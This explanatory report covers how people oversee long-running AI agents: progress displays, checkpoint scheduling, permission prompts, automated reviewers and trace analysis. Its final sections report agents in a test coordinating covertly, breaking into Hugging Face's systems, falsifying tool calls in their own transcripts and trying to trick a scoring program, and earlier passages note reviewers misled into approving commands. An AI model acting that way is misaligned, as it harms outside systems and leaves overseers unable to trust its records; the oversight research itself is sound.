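Reducing the detail in updates as an agent proves reliable is harder on long runs. It requires a measure of reliability, and the researchers suggest using how often people accept, correct or override the assistant. A driver soon finds out if the route is wrong, but the shop's engineer may not learn until Saturday that the index was the wrong fix. An engineer who has stopped reading the updates makes no corrections at all, which makes the agent look reliable by this measure.

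### Stepping through a spreadsheet with PISTA

A person who wants to change the agent's work, not just follow it, needs the agent to pause. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) describes PISTA, a Microsoft Excel add-in that works in steps and waits for the user after each one. In an early trial with eight people, very small steps were tedious and large ones were hard to check. PISTA therefore stops when the agent changes data or formulas, or makes a decision that affects later steps, and groups the minor operations in between.

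PISTA first lists the assumptions it is about to make, such as how to treat missing values, and the user can change them. At each stop after that, the user sees what the agent did and why, the formula it used, and which cells the formula reads and writes. If one formula fills 500 cells, PISTA shows it once, whereas the trial version highlighted all the affected cells. The user can ask a question or edit the step. If the edit affects later work, PISTA keeps the original sequence and starts a new branch from that point, so the user can switch between the two and compare them.

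Sixteen people, mostly graduate students, each did one task with PISTA and one with a stripped-down version that applied all its changes at once and then summarized them. Each financial task had five parts and involved about 15 minutes of work.

| Measure, average per session | PISTA | Stripped-down version |
|---|---|---|
| Share of task parts completed | 53% | 50% |
| Issues found | 2.12 | 1.75 |
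| Length of a prompt, in words | 13 | 28 |
| Points made when explaining the agent's work | 4.38 | 2.94 |

The participants understood the agent's work better with PISTA and could correct it with shorter instructions. Both differences were statistically significant. The evidence on errors is much weaker. Participants found slightly more issues with PISTA, but Sabouri and colleagues report no significance test for this difference, and the count includes issues that the tool itself pointed out. The spreadsheets were not noticeably better either, since people completed about half of the task parts with both versions.

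Participants' comments about control were clearer. They rated their control over the agent higher with PISTA, and 12 of the 16 felt more ownership of the result. One described the stripped-down version as "some black box model" that did whatever it wanted. With that version, many hesitated to ask for corrections because the agent might redo everything and break parts that were already right. Branching removed much of that risk, and 15 of the 16 used it. Only six used the display of formulas and cell ranges, the feature that most helps users verify a step.

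Sabouri and colleagues conclude that taking part in the work produces better-calibrated trust, but their results show only more trust. One participant trusted PISTA enough that they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" when checking. That would be a benefit if PISTA's results had been more accurate than the other version's, but the two were about equally accurate.

An overnight agent can't wait for a click after every step, but PISTA's rule for choosing where to pause is still useful for deciding what to report. In the checkout run, dropping the payment provider at 20:05 shaped everything after it, so that decision belongs in an interim report even though it changed no data. Branching would let the engineer restart the run from 20:05 the next morning, with an instruction to check busy hours, and keep the original for comparison. This is easy for a spreadsheet, which PISTA can save at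 every step. For the shop, the harness would also have to restore the test system and the database copy to their state at 20:05.

### The dispute over Claude Code's display

In early 2026, Anthropic shortened the activity list in Claude Code. Instead of naming each file the agent read, the list now showed a line such as "Read 3 files", which users could expand by pressing a key. According to Briefly's *Anthropic tries to hide Claude's AI actions. Devs hate it*, a digest of press coverage, developers objected because they used the file names to check security, see whether the agent was looking in the right place, review a conversation later, and interrupt before the agent wasted tokens. One wrote that the names help to "catch mistakes early and steer the conversation". The digest also quotes a defence of the change, that a simpler display lets people concentrate on code changes and command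 output.

A separate change hid the model's thinking from the display. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, said that most people don't look at it, that hiding it doesn't change how the model thinks, and that leaving out the summaries makes the tool respond faster. Users could turn the summaries back on.

Details that people rarely look at can still be valuable. A file name, for example, matters most in the rare run where the agent opens the wrong file. In the checkout example, the agent saved its payment data as payments_1500.csv. An engineer who saw that name in the activity list might have realized that the data started at 15:00 and wondered about the rest of the day. A summary such as "Read 1 file" would not have prompted that question, but the name would have been hard to spot among 200 lines of file names.

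The way people supervise agents is also changing. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Cat Wu of Anthropic recalls that when she used the first version of Claude Code in early 2025, she watched every small step, often refused permission, and asked whether the agent had checked particular files. By July 2026, according to Willison, a version of Claude used through Slack was landing 65% of the team's product code changes. For work like that, a complete list of files that a reviewer can open afterwards is probably more useful than a live one. Shortening the display does little harm if the full list is one key press away and stays in the trace.

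### What mid-run reports cost

Every update takes some of the reader's attention. Kirmayr and colleagues expect how much it takes to depend on whether the update competes with what the person is already doing. An engineer who reads an agent's messages while writing code uses the same abilities for both, unlike a driver who listens to an assistant while steering. Two participants in the Magentic-UI study wanted the agent to batch its questions. A long-running agent could do the same with its reports, sending a message only when its main finding or plan changes and leaving everything else on a page the engineer can consult. Whether the agent should also wait for an answer is a separate decision.

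An early finding can also cause anchoring, in which people adjust too little from the first answer they hear. An engineer who reads at ten that the database is probably at fault may read the morning report as confirmation and skip the payment logs. The agent can have the same problem, because the engineer's reply goes into its prompt. If the engineer answers "good, that makes sense", the model may treat the approval as further evidence, although the engineer was only reacting to the model's report. Neither the car experiment nor the PISTA study tested for this, and the car assistant never had to retract anything. Listing the open alternatives should help, as should stating in each report what has changed since the last one, including any findings the agent has withdrawn.

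The text on the screen may also not match what the agent did. A model often writes its status line before it makes the tool call, so "checking this afternoon's payments" can stay on the screen after a query that covered only one hour, or after one that failed. In some systems, a second model writes the updates while the first one works, which adds a delay and a chance that the second model misreads the work. The harness can avoid much of this by building the status line from the tool call, for example "payment logs, 15:00 to 16:00, 412 payments", and by marking a step as done only when there is a result to link to. In the checkout run, a display that relied on the agent's words could have shown the larger load test, which the agent planned but never ran, as the current step until morning.

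## Deciding when the agent should stop for a human check

The agent keeps working whether or not the engineer reads its interim reports. At a checkpoint, it stops until a person has checked the work so far. In the invented checkout run, stopping after each of the 200 tool calls would keep the engineer up all night. If the engineer checked only once, in the morning, they might have to search the whole run for a mistake made at eight the previous evening, and they would lose all the work that depended on it.

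People who use agents heavily already have little attention to spare. According to the business publication Inc. Russia, Anthropic studied its own workforce and found that agents in Claude sessions spend 80% of the time waiting for a person to reply. Even a non-technical employee would need about half the working day to read everything their agents produce.

### A model for placing checkpoints

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) look for the set of checkpoints that gets a person to a correct result in the least time. Their model follows a cycle they observed in people using agents. At a checkpoint, the person confirms whether the current state of the work is right. If it is wrong, they diagnose the problem by going back to the last point they verified and inspecting each step in turn until they find the first wrong one. They then correct the agent by explaining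 the mistake, and the agent redoes the work from that step onwards.

Suppose a run has *N* steps, the person has verified everything up to step *i*, and the next checkpoint comes after step *j*. The expected time from there to the end of the run is T[*i*,*j*]:

```
T[i,j] = time to confirm the state after step j
       + P(steps i+1 to j are all right) × best(j)
       + sum, for each step m from i+1 to j, of
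             P(step m is the first wrong one)
             × ( time to diagnose steps i+1 to m
                 + time to correct step m
                 + time to redo steps m to j
                 + best(m−1) )
```

Here best(*j*) is the expected remaining time after step *j* if the next checkpoint is in the best place. It is zero after the last step.

The person always spends the confirmation time. The second line covers the case where nothing has gone wrong since step *i*. Its probability is the product of the steps' individual chances of being right. The remaining lines cover the cases where a step was wrong. For the third step after *i* to be the first wrong one, the two before it must be right, so if each step is right 90% of the time, the probability is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 8.1%. The agent could get the repeated steps wrong again, so after the redo the person knows only that the work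 is right up to step *m* − 1, and the calculation continues from there.

A program finds the best checkpoints by working backwards from the last step, which is always followed by a check. If only that step is unverified, there is one possible next checkpoint. If the last two steps are unverified, there are two, and the program calculates the time for each and keeps the shorter. It repeats this until it reaches the start. A run of 200 steps has 20,100 possible pairs of *i* and *j*, which a computer can search quickly. Zhou and colleagues leave correction time out of this search because the person has to explain every mistake whatever the schedule.

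The model also takes as input the chance that each step is right. Zhou and colleagues suggest starting with published test results and updating the estimate as the agent works. If earlier results count as nine successes and one failure, the estimate is 90%, and one more failure lowers it to 9/11, or about 82%. In their simulation of a 16-step image-editing task, the model placed a checkpoint after nearly every step when each step was right 70% of the time or less. When each step was right 99% of the time, it placed only one checkpoint, at the end.

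### A two-step case by hand

Suppose a run has two steps, each with a 70% chance of being right. Confirming a state and diagnosing a step each take 1 unit of time. The figures below are calculated from the formula, without correction time, and are not results from the paper.

If redoing a step also costs 1, the backward search starts with a person who has verified step 1. Call the expected time for the last step *L*:

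```
L = 1 + 0.3 × (1 + 1 + L)        so  L = 1.6 / 0.7 = 2.29
```

*L* appears on both sides because a wrong step returns the person to the same position as before. This also happens at the start of the run whenever the first unchecked step is wrong. The program therefore has to solve an equation at each stage instead of just looking up results it already has.

With one check at the end, the expected time is *E*:

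```
E = 1 + 0.3  × (1 + 2 + E)       mistake in step 1
      + 0.21 × (2 + 1 + L)       mistake in step 2
                                 so  E = 3.01 / 0.7 = 4.30
```

A mistake in step 1 takes one inspection to find, but the agent has to redo both steps. A mistake in step 2 takes two inspections and one redo. With a check after each step, the expected time is *B*:

```
B = 1 + 0.7 × L + 0.3 × (1 + 1 + B)
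                                 so  B = 3.20 / 0.7 = 4.57
```

Checking only at the end is slightly faster. If redoing a step costs 3, the order reverses:

| Cost of redoing a step | Check only at the end | Check after both steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.30 | 4.57 |
| 3 | 6.87 | 6.29 |

The two strategies break even at a redo cost of about 1.63. In the checkout run, the agent based ten hours of work on the conclusion it reached at 20:05, so a one-minute check then would have been well worth the time if the engineer had noticed the problem.

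### Evidence for intermediate checks

Zhou and colleagues first watched eight people use existing agents for five tasks each, such as booking a hotel or turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end, though one said having to check every step would be a reason to do the work without an agent. The agents' most common error was an activity list that didn't match what the agent did. In one case the list showed a click on 4 July, but the screenshot showed 9 July.

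In five of the 40 trials, participants failed to identify an error. In two, the error was a debatable choice of hotel, which was slightly more expensive but had better transport. In the other three, which used the cooking game Overcooked, participants saw that the result was wrong but missed the step that caused it, because they expected the agent to correct itself later.

The main experiment had 48 participants and used a simulated agent to keep speed and errors the same under both strategies. Each participant did three kinds of task, once with the model's checkpoints and once with a single check at the end.

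| Task | Steps | Chance that a step is right | Time saved with checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 8 | 87.5% | 17.4% |
| Image editing | 12 | 91% | 7.5% |
| Overcooked | 16 | 93% | 15.6% |

Intermediate checks cut average time by 13.54%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 39 participants (81%) preferred them. The checks saved about 29% of the time when the mistake came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late.

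The average probably overstates the saving in ordinary use. Each comparison used two trials with a mistake in the same place, but at the study's error rates about a third of runs would contain no mistake (0.91^12 is 32%, for example). In those runs, extra checks only add time. The experiment also had no group with checks at regular or random points. In a simulation, Zhou and colleagues' schedules did only slightly better than the best random ones. When all steps are about equally reliable, choosing a sensible number of checks seems to matter more than exactly where they go.

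### Where the model's assumptions fail

The model assumes that each decision is clearly right or wrong. The agent's conclusion at 20:05 was too strong for its evidence, but an engineer might reasonably accept it as a working assumption. There is also no obvious way to estimate the probability that a decision to stop looking is right, because published tests mostly score whole tasks.

The model also assumes that a mistake makes all later work wrong until a person steps in. This fits the payment provider but not a crashed program. For agents that often repair their own mistakes, the model overestimates the rework and schedules too many checks.

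The assumption that a person recognizes every mistake is harder to accept, since participants in Zhou and colleagues' own study missed some. In the model, once a person approves a state, everything before it counts as correct and the person never goes back to it. Suppose 70% of steps are right, and a reviewer approves all of those but catches only 80% of mistakes. About 8% of the steps the reviewer approves will then be wrong (0.06/0.76). If reviewers become less attentive with each additional check, adding stops could let more mistakes through.

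The model treats an hour of the agent's time as equal to an hour of the person's. That was reasonable in the experiment, where participants sat and waited, and the agent's work accounted for 78% of the total time. In an overnight run, the engineer's attention matters more than the agent's time, which is a reason for fewer checks. The timing of a check also matters. A stop at ten in the evening may take a few minutes, but after a stop at two in the morning the agent would sit idle until the engineer woke up. The model can weight confirmation differently at each step, so a developer could assign a very high weight to steps that are likely to fall at night. Zhou and colleagues did not test this.

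### Three other reasons to stop

Few products schedule checkpoints in this way. Agents more often stop because an action needs permission, because the model asks for help, or because a monitor intervenes. The last column applies each trigger to the invented decision to drop the payment provider:

| Trigger | What stops the run | Effect on the decision at 20:05 |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled checkpoint | A planned point in the work | The engineer sees the decision at the next stop and may notice the quiet hour |
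| Permission prompt | An action outside the agent's permissions | None, since the engineer had already granted read access to the logs |
| Agent's question | The model judges that it needs help | None, since the agent considers the matter closed |
| Automated monitor | A program or second model detects a dangerous action | None, since nothing dangerous happens |

A permission prompt asks whether the agent may do something, whereas a checkpoint asks whether its work so far is right.

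### Permission prompts and approval fatigue

In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, as Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains. Codex works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can act freely. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists the actions that need approval, including edits outside the permitted folders, blocked network requests and visits to new websites.

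People approve nearly all of Claude Code's permission requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports an approval rate of 93%, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%. Anthropic attributes part of this to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention after many prompts. Many people also avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, and nearly half of command-line users had written rules that approve certain commands automatically. Most of those rules were broad enough to allow practically any command.

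A high approval rate can come from careful reviewers who receive mostly harmless requests or from careless ones who click "approve" without reading. If 97% of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 97%. Even OpenAI's automated reviewer, which doesn't get tired, approves about 99% of the requests it receives. To tell these cases apart, someone has to insert requests that a careful reviewer would reject and count how many are approved.

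Anthropic tested whether people notice dangerous permission prompts, using 1,053 paid testers who worked on coding tasks without knowing what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Real users reject 3% of all prompts. Someone who rejected prompts at random at that rate would catch 3% of the dangerous ones, so testers who had seen 50 or more prompts did little better than chance. This comparison is rough because the testers and the real users were different people.

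The testers also worked in an environment set up for the study, so they risked less than developers working on their own code. Anthropic ran the study to support a change to its own product. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that confirmation fatigue is real but wants more independent verification of Anthropic's safety claims. Still, the catch rate would have to be several times higher before individual prompts became a dependable safeguard.

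Users respond differently to larger decisions, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. This suggests that they read plans more closely than commands. But the only reason to reject a harmless command is that it is unnecessary, so the rate could also reflect the greater number of reasons to reject a plan, including taste.

### How often people interrupt

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. New users, those with fewer than 50 sessions, let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks something or is interrupted.

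Anthropic interprets the figures to mean that experienced users stop approving each action and instead watch the work, stepping in when necessary. The figures are consistent with this but don't establish it. Experienced users may interrupt more because they give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction, or because turning off approval prompts leaves them fewer other ways to steer. Users supplied missing context or corrections in only 32% of interruptions, while 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The interruption rate also doesn't measure how often users should have stepped in to stop a mistake but didn't.

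The data provide little evidence about overnight runs. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and in January 2026 only one turn in a thousand lasted more than about 45 minutes. Uninterrupted runs have become longer since then. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. In auto mode, a second model reviews actions in place of the user.

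Anthropic advises policymakers against requiring a person to approve every action. It has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, but the tester study supports the advice. Anthropic proposes that the standard should instead be whether a person can intervene, but that ability is only useful if the person can see that something is wrong.

### When the agent asks for help

An agent can also stop because it needs input from the user. In Anthropic's data, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Claude Code stopped to clarify vague or incomplete requests in 13% of cases and to ask for approval in 11%. A Claude model classified these reasons, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude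 may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

Such questions take little of a person's attention and work well when the agent can tell what information it lacks. But an agent that is confidently wrong won't ask, and the tests by Rabanser and colleagues suggest that models are poor at telling their successes from their failures. The checkout agent would ask for a missing password, but it has no reason to ask about a suspected cause that it has wrongly ruled out.

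The way an agent puts a question can also influence the answer. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* describes an experiment in which 50 analysts used Claude Code to evaluate a fictional advice programme for farms. The analysts had to make four decisions, each between two reasonable options. Without telling them, Anthropic's researchers had picked one option in each decision at random and instructed the agent to argue for it without distorting the data. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. Analysts who had already stated a preference switched 60% of the time when the agent argued for the other option.

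Both options were reasonable, so switching was not necessarily a mistake. UA.News' *Analysts chose AI's position in 86% of cases* adds that the experiment covered a single task with agents set up to take sides. Still, the result is a reason not to count a person's agreement with an agent's recommendation as an independent check. The engineer would probably say yes if the checkout agent asked, "The payment provider looks fine, shall I move on to the database?" The agent could instead say, "I have checked one hour of payment logs. Which other hours are busy?", which would draw on something the engineer knows and the agent doesn't.

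### When a monitor pauses the run

An automated reviewer can make most permission decisions without stopping the run. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes the reviewer in Codex, a separate agent that judges each request to leave the sandbox by considering the user's intentions, the security rules and the likely effect. OpenAI separates this decision from the main agent because that agent's job is to complete the task, so it could treat a boundary as an obstacle. If the reviewer refuses, the main agent is supposed to look for a substantially safer route or stop and ask the user.

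Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI:

| Stage | Number of actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Went to the automated reviewer | 720 |
| Approved by the reviewer | 713 |
| Refused, and the agent found a safer route | 4 |
| Refused, and the agent asked the user | 3 |

A person can read three requests properly, but in manual mode they would have received all 720. The automated reviewer refused 90.3% of artificial test cases in which an agent went too far, for example by deleting data irreversibly. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers have misled the reviewer into approving commands and that it never sees what the agent does inside the sandbox. It also isn't designed to catch a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

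Claude Code's auto mode works in a similar way and hands control back to the user after it refuses three actions in a row or 20 in a session. In the study with 1,053 testers, it blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands. Of the 116 it allowed, people stopped only six, so requiring approval from both would have raised the catch rate to just 89.6%.

Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work may explain some of the gap.

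These reviewers judge one action at a time, whereas OpenAI's monitor reviews whole runs for breaches of the user's constraints. For the checkout run, a monitor would need a different instruction, such as to pause whenever the agent rejects a possible cause after checking less data than its conclusion covers. This is possible, but a model would have to judge the strength of evidence, and every false alarm would use up some of the human attention the monitor is supposed to save.

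### Choosing stops for the checkout run

A natural time for the check is ten in the evening, when the engineer looks in anyway. While the agent waits for a reply, it can prepare the load test, which it will need whatever the engineer says about the payment logs, and leave open which possible cause to investigate next.

The other stop should come before anyone adds the index to the live database, even if the agent has been right every night for a month. Zhou and colleagues propose studying mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions regardless of the agent's estimated accuracy, because their model includes only time, not harm. Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic still recommends that users review high-risk changes, such as those to production systems. At that stop, the engineer should see that the test with two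 million orders is missing before reaching the button that approves the change.

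## Finding the decisive step in a long record

In the invented checkout run, the shop adds the index and the checkout stalls again on Saturday afternoon. The decisive mistake came at 20:05, when the agent dropped the payment provider. Nothing failed at that moment, so the trace has no error message to search for. An investigator who works backwards from the stall first reaches the load test at 04:12, about eight hours after the mistake, and may blame it because it used only 40,000 orders.

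### What makes a step decisive

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, offer a definition that fits any failed run. Take one mistaken step, replace it with a correct one, leave everything before it unchanged and let the later steps adjust. If the run would then have succeeded, the mistake was a decisive error. With *Z* = 1 for a failed run and *Z* = 0 for a successful one, step *t* is decisive when:

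```
Z(original run) = 1   and   Z(run with step t corrected) = 0
```

If several steps qualify, Zhang and colleagues pick the earliest.

If the checkout agent had concluded at 20:05 that one quiet hour was weak evidence, it would probably have looked at Saturday's payments and found the delays, so the 20:05 step qualifies. Correcting the midnight summary to say that the agent had checked only one hour might also have saved the run, but the summary came later. The query at 20:04 came earlier, and asking for a whole week of logs would have saved the run too. Careful investigators could disagree about whether the query counts, because it counts only if asking for one hour was a mistake rather than a sensible way to start.

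The definition also depends on what would have happened if the step had been different, which no trace contains. If the harness can restore the state at 20:05, the investigator can rerun the rest of the night's work from there with the corrected conclusion. This should be done several times because the output varies. Otherwise, the investigator has to judge from the record what would have happened.

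### Who&When

To test whether a language model can make this judgement, Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failed runs in a dataset called Who&When. In each run, a team of agents tried to answer a question that required research on the web or in files. Software assembled 126 of the teams, each for a single question, and their runs lasted at most ten steps. The other 58 runs came from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents, and lasted up to 130 steps.

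Three experts labelled the runs. Each took a third of them, named the responsible agent and the decisive step, explained the choice and noted any doubts. They then discussed the doubtful cases until all three agreed, and each checked another expert's labels for consistency. They had doubts about 15–30% of their labels. The work took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per run, partly because they had to open the web pages an agent had visited to see whether the information was there. The experts worked from the logs, so their labels are careful opinions about what a correction would have changed.

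Zhang and colleagues then gave the logs to GPT-4o in three ways. It read the whole log at once, or it read one step after another and stopped at the first mistake it saw, or it repeatedly chose the half of the log that contained the mistake until one step remained. These are the averages over short and long runs, with and without the correct answer to the team's question:

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
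|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |

The best score for finding the decisive step was 14.2%, barely better than guessing. On the short runs, GPT-4o scored 25.5% when it read one step at a time and had the correct answer to the question. Without the answer it scored 15.3%, below the 19.1% for a random guess. On the 58 Magentic-One runs, it found the right step in only four or five.

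Each method has a weakness that helps explain this. A model that reads the whole record at once can identify the agent that caused the failure, but has trouble picking out a single line in a long text. Reading step by step lets the model process each line more closely, but it must judge each step before reading the later ones. It may stop at an early mistake that another agent corrected two steps later. In the checkout run, it might stop at the agent's early suspicion of the discount codes, which did no harm.

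All three methods did worse on longer runs, and on runs of 93 to 130 steps they found the exact step close to 0% of the time. For comparison, the checkout run has 200 tool calls. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, which reason before they answer, did not consistently do better than GPT-4o. Combining two methods, so that the model first names the agent and then goes through only that agent's steps, raised the score on the Magentic-One runs to 12.3%, but cost almost nine times as much as a single reading.

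The results look more useful if the model only has to find the approximate step. Reading the whole log at once scored 43% on the Magentic-One runs when any answer within five steps of the labelled one counted as correct. All three methods also correctly identified which of Magentic-One's agents caused the most failures overall, because many of their individual mistakes cancelled out. In 2025, a developer could have used these methods to decide which part of a system to improve, but someone investigating a single run could not have relied on them.

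### TRAIL

Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *TRAIL*, set a different task, which is to find every error in a trace and name its type. They sort errors into three areas. The examples in the last column are from the invented run:

| Area | Types of error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Invented facts or tool results, misread results, wrong choice of tool, bad formatting, ignored instructions | Reading one quiet hour as proof for all hours |
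| System execution | Wrong tool descriptions, missing access keys, failed services, exhausted memory, timeouts | The full order table does not fit on the test system |
| Planning and coordination | Lost context, needless repetition, drift from the goal, poor division of work | The midnight summary omits that the check covered one hour |

Four people with experience in software engineering and debugging labelled 148 traces, at 30 to 40 minutes per trace. The traces use the OpenTelemetry format and record agents answering research questions and repairing software. The annotators found 841 errors, almost six per trace, and rated the impact of each. Deshpande and colleagues report high agreement between annotators on a separate set of 63 traces. About 42% of the errors were bad formatting or ignored instructions, and many of these had little effect. The mix of errors is somewhat artificial, because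 the researchers gave the coding agent extra rules, such as a limit on output length, to provoke errors.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the eight models tested. On the research traces, it located errors with 54.6% accuracy, but only 18.3% when it also had to identify the type of error. On the coding traces, the figures were 23.8% and 5.0%. Three of the models could not process the coding traces because these averaged more than 600,000 tokens. The paper's headline score of 11% combines location and type across both sets. An investigator who is going to read the passage anyway cares more about the location, so the headline score understates how useful the model was.

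The scores for lost context are more worrying. Almost every model scored zero on this type of error, and the best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 0.18 out of 1. To recognize such an error, a reader has to compare two distant places in the trace, such as the payment query at 20:04 and the summary at midnight. TRAIL also doesn't measure whether a model can identify the error that decided the outcome. Even with a perfect score, a model could give the investigator a correct list of six errors without indicating which one to fix.

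These scores come from models dating from 2024 and 2025. Current models would probably do better, though neither test shows by how much. Work from 2026 suggests that better records also help. Shah and Kathrotia planted faults in 240 runs and report that their audit records, which cover steps such as compaction, revealed causes that logs of tool calls alone did not. They were testing their own system on planted faults, so real failures may be harder to locate. In the checkout run, though, a record linking the midnight summary to the messages it replaced would lead the investigator straight to the 20:04 query.

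### How language models read a log

A program that reads logs usually begins by splitting them, because a long run does not fit into one prompt. Splitting can separate a cause from its effect. If one piece of the checkout run ends at midnight, the next piece contains "payment provider ruled out" but nothing to show the model reading it that this might be wrong. *TraceSIR* (2026) shortens the traces instead. One agent condenses each trace into a compact format meant to keep the important behaviour, another looks for problems and their causes, and a third writes a report that covers several runs. The condensing agent can drop the line that matters, just as compaction can. According to the paper, the quality of the analysis depends on the underlying model, especially for complex code, and the method assumes a moderate number of runs.

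An exact search takes less compute than a model and finds every match, but it misses the same idea in different words. Searching the checkout run for "ruled out" would not return the place where the agent wrote "the discount codes look fine". A model can find both if the investigator asks it to label each passage where the agent abandons a possible cause. Clustering then groups similar passages, so the investigator sees, say, three abandoned causes instead of forty separate remarks.

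The model should also return the exact passage behind each label, with its position in the trace. Software can check that the passage exists, which catches invented quotations. A person still has to read it in context, because a real quotation can still fail to support the label. An evidence graph makes this easier by linking the passage to the conclusions that depend on it.

### Why most warnings about rare steps are false

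Even a very accurate reader produces mostly false warnings when it looks for something rare. Suppose a record has 10,000 steps, of which five are decisive. A model flags 90% of the decisive steps and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

```
true flags     0.90 × 5      =   4.5
false flags    0.01 × 9,995  = 100
share right    4.5 / 104.5   =   4.3%
```

An investigator would therefore open about 23 flags for each correct one. Catching all five decisive steps would raise the share of correct flags only to 4.8%. Cutting the false flags from 1% to 0.1% of ordinary steps would raise it to 31%, so developers of such readers gain far more by reducing false flags than by catching more decisive steps.

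How much it helps to have a second model check the flags depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. If it has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent, about four true flags and one false one remain, so 80% are right. But models with similar training tend to misread the same passages. If the second model accepts half of the false flags, only about 7.5% of the remaining flags are right.

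Grouping similar flags saves work without changing the error rate. If 60 of the 100 false flags concern the same harmless database warning, the investigator can read three of them and set the group aside. But the group may also contain a decisive step, which the investigator would then miss. Ranking lets the investigator start with the flags that look most serious. If the top 20 include four of the decisive steps, one in five is right. But this ranking would not help much in the checkout run, because a step that ends an inquiry after one clean result looks like ordinary progress.

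### The records of the Hugging Face incident

The largest published example of this kind of reading concerns a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must exploit a specified weakness in a piece of software. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages on an improvised board, and about 700 of those took part in the attack.

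For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research examined the records over six days at OpenAI's offices. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to investigate, including what the agents did, why, whether they worked together and whether they tried to conceal it.

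The investigators worked mainly from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. The copy had 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files, which came to more than 70,000 messages and files once reassembled. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 150 hours to read a transcript of three million tokens, and about a hundred working years to read 1,300 of that length.

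At first, METR had a much smaller set of about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check for gaps, the investigators drew random messages from the board and looked in the transcripts for the agents that had written them. For 15 messages about the attack, they found only three authors. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and estimated that the set contained roughly 30% of the activity.

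OpenAI then supplied every ExploitGym transcript from the period that mentioned the board. This time the investigators traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact tool call that wrote them and found a likely author for six more. They concluded that they had transcripts from nearly all the relevant agents, covering a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The rest was missing mainly because some working environments had been reset and some transcripts broke off early. The investigators could check this because the board and the transcripts were separate records of the same events.

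The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. METR reconstructed them from timestamps that appeared in the transcripts, such as those in web server replies, and estimated the times in between. When the investigators tested this method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating them, the median error was 12 seconds, but estimates could be off by hours where timestamps were sparse. This reconstruction would be unnecessary if the harness recorded the time of each action, which is easy to do.

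### How METR read them

METR used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading. In each of twelve sweeps, the model searched all the transcripts for one kind of behaviour, such as agents deceiving people or helping other agents with no benefit to themselves. It explained the context of each passage it picked out, assigned the passage a subcategory and rated its importance from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the top-rated passages and a random sample of the rest, questioned additional agents about particular transcripts, and wrote up the results. The investigators read selected passages themselves.

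The messages on the board were short and full of abbreviations, which made them hard to understand out of context. The investigators had the model find the most important messages that each agent wrote or read, along with what the agent was doing at the time. A smaller model, GPT-5.6 Terra, used this context to sort the messages into 56 lines of work. It often confused two broad groups of work, attempts to alter transcripts and attempts to trick the test's scoring program, so METR merged them.

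The sweeps produced false positives and also missed real cases. A search for one rare type of message returned 351 entries, most of which METR expects to be false positives. A sweep for deception missed that some agents had falsified the tool calls shown in their own transcripts. A later sweep for tampering found this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, but still missed a case the investigators already knew of. The falsifications the investigators saw were small, obvious tests, and the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. A reader tends to find what it is asked to look for, which seriously limits an investigation of unexpected behaviour.

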